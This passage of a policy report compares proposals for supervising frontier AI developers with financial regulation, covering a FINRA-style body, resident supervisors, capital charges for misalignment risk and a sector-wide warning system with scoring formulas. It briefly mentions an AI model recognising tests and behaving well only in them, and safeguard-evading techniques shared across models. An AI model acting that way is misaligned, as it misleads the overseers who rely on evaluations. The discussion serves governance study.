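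The closest parallel to the CSE program is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which focuses on internal controls and independent audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. On 3 December the government and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

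Outside auditors would improve on the CSE program, in which the SEC let firms' own employees do the auditing. But the AI companies will hire the auditors, who may hope to be hired again. The CSE program also gave firms a stronger reason to stay, because a firm that left would have lost its easier capital rules. An AI developer can abandon a nonbinding accord without breaking the law, though it would have to consider how a government that has already used export controls against Anthropic might react.

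### Proposals borrowed from finance

Several people have proposed adapting financial regulation to AI. For each proposal, the table gives the failure it is best suited to fix and the one it would most obviously leave in place.

| Proposal | Failure it would address | Failure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the company instead of the AI model | A measure that omits risks outside the AI model tested | Warnings without action |
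| Supervised self-regulation | A supervisor without power or staff | Risks that the whole industry overlooks |
| Continuous on-site supervision | A supervisor without enough staff or information | Warnings without action |
| Capital charges for misalignment risk | Warnings without consequences | Shading |
| Sector-wide early warning | Risks that no single developer can see | A supervisor without power |

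### Regulating the company

Many AI rules apply to models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such thresholds become less suitable over time. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation to produce them, and a smaller model, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many leading models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than the bill's threshold.

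How to count computing is also open to interpretation. It may be unclear whether the total includes the computing a developer uses to generate training data with an AI model, or to restart a failed training run from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, much as banks exploited the boundaries of Basel I's categories.

They would instead cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing, which would be five to ten firms in the United States. A supervisor could then look at everything the company does, including risks that no test of a finished AI model covers, such as how the company protects its research secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems.

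The CSE program followed the same logic, since it covered whole groups instead of only their broker-dealers. The SEC was right to look at the whole group, and it saw a good deal, but Bear Stearns and Lehman still failed. Regulating the company lets a supervisor see more, but it doesn't determine how the supervisor will respond.

### A self-regulatory body for AI

The proposal with the most political support is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Membership is compulsory, members fund FINRA, and the SEC can change its rules. Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI version on 14 July 2026. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog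 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's input. That regulator would reportedly answer to the SEC, which ran the CSE program.

Thomas has the most detailed design. An AI model would have to pass the body's safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it. A government agency would approve every rule. It could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. The body would pay its engineers about $1 million a year each, which Congress probably wouldn't let a government agency do. A hundred of them would cost $100 million a year. A levy on companies that supply computing power would cover the budget.

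This would do much to solve the problem of staff and legal power, but less to address shared assumptions. Employees on loan from the developers would help write the rules, and they would tend to overlook the same dangers as their colleagues.

Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against each other, because any given rule costs some of them more than others. That is plausible for rules that hurt mainly one company. When a rule is expensive for everyone, no member has much reason to defend it, and in 2003 the securities industry mostly asked the SEC for easier terms. The small number of developers makes this worse. FINRA was the main regulator of about 5,000 broker-dealers in 2008, so few of them could have had much influence over it alone. In a body with fewer than ten members, each could have much more influence.

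The main protection Thomas proposes is a board on which independent governors outnumber those from industry. But a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones, which would give the developers a veto over the people meant to restrain them. Thomas argues that the governors need the industry's respect. That is fair, but someone acceptable to the large developers may not be the best choice to confront one of them.

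Critics question the basic approach as well as its details. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, thinks self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but should never be all of it, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the history of securities self-regulation gives reason to doubt that the appealing division of labour, with experts running the tests and the government keeping the final say, would stay so clear. The approach also raises constitutional doubts, because American courts don't let a private body's rules bind anyone without government approval.

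The developers may act before Congress does. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies plan to set up their own body modelled on FINRA. It would be only an industry association unless, like FINRA, it had a public agency above it and a law that made membership compulsory.

### Supervisors who stay

A regulator could also assign each developer a permanent team with the right to see internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank groups, compared with the SEC's three monitors per investment bank. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people, which is affordable.

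Supervisors who can ask any question are harder to mislead than those who rely on a standard form. Valukas thought that a basic question from the SEC might have uncovered Repo 105. Continuous attention also suits AI because some of the most serious risks could come from models that a developer uses internally, long before a release prompts an assessment.

The bank cases also show the limits of on-site supervision, however. JPMorgan had a resident supervisor in 2012, and the SEC and the New York Fed had teams inside Lehman for the last six months before it failed. Supervisors who spend years with one company may also adopt its views. An agency can rotate them and make them wait before taking a job in the industry, but each rotation loses some of the knowledge that justified a permanent team. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came fairly close to the access a resident supervisor has, but METR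 had no power to order changes.

### Charging for misalignment

A capital charge would require a developer to hold money in reserve in proportion to the risk that its AI models act against people's intentions. The reserve would be small for a model whose outputs mathematicians could largely verify and large for one whose reasoning no one could check. The attraction is that a bad test result would cost the developer money without an official having to decide to act.

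Tying reserve requirements to measured safety would also give AI developers the same incentive banks had to shade their risk measurements. Suppose a developer has $40 billion of annual revenue and must hold 25% of that in reserve for unverifiable AI models but only 10% for those that pass outside tests. Moving all its models into the safer class would free $6 billion. That sum would depend on a measurement far less reliable than a bank's estimate of default.

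The reserve would not serve the same purpose as bank capital either. The developer's $10 billion could compensate the victims of a $1 billion cyberattack, but it could not cover the losses from a pandemic. A charge based on revenue would also require no reserve for an AI model that a company uses only for its own research, because such a model earns no revenue.

### Warnings for the whole sector

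Bank supervisors before 2008 mostly looked at one firm at a time and missed the danger of many firms holding similar assets. AI developers could share a weakness in the same way, since a technique for getting around the safeguards on one company's model may well work on others. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would collect reports from all developers and pass them to expert groups, each with a plan agreed in advance. These plans address the problem of warnings that no one acts on.

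The proposal also has three scores, which would determine how much testing and security an AI model needs, roughly as risk-weighted assets determine capital. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned AI model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A and R, which run from 0 to 1, measure the AI model's autonomy and reach relative to the highest levels seen in the sector. For an AI model trained with 10²⁷ operations, an A of 0.6 and an R of 0.5 give a score of 3 × 10²⁶. If the developer judges A to be 0.4 instead, the score falls by a third.

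The second score counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the AI model's internals counts in full, and an hour with ordinary outside access counts as a fifth of an hour. A thousand hours of testing by a fully independent outsider with ordinary access would count as 200. The third score measures how consistently the AI model behaves safely under pressure. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would get a misleadingly high score.

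Mehta calls the gaming of these scores the proposal's most important weakness and borrows the remedies from Basel. Developers would publish a score calculated from standard tables next to their own, and outside auditors could challenge the inputs. These remedies are sensible, but someone first has to write a table that defines the difference between an autonomy score of 0.4 and one of 0.6.

Another weakness comes from measuring A and R against the rest of the sector. If every company's AI models became twice as autonomous, all the values of A would stay the same. The first score would then miss part of the build-up the system is supposed to detect, although Mehta's index of sector-wide surges also uses test results that might reveal it.

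Legal authority is the larger gap. Mehta suggests two possible hosts for the system, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre. Neither can require developers to report incidents. The system would start as a voluntary pilot, and Mehta concedes that a later government could misuse the reports.

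### The case for self-assessment

All these proposals still rely on developers for much of their information, with good reason. The people who understand an AI model best usually work for the company that built it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* quotes CAISI's view that assessing leading AI models takes "large-scale, quick-turnaround, high-signal evaluations" and methods that keep changing. If a government fixed the tests in law, they would probably be out of date within a year.

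Rules written entirely by outsiders have a poor record too. Banks exploited Basel I's fixed weights for more than a decade, and the official model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac predicted the crash no better than the banks' risk models did. After 2008, regulators still let banks use their own estimates for most loans, within limits such as the output floor. They evidently thought the banks' information was useful even though the banks had a reason to skew it.

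That precedent supports self-assessment less than it first appears to. Regulators kept risk models mainly where banks had plenty of data, and abolished them for operational risk, where banks had far too few records to estimate the rarest losses. An AI developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe has even less data. But bank regulators could replace the operational risk models with a simple formula based on income. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, so a regulator that banned self-assessment today would have no other calculation to use.
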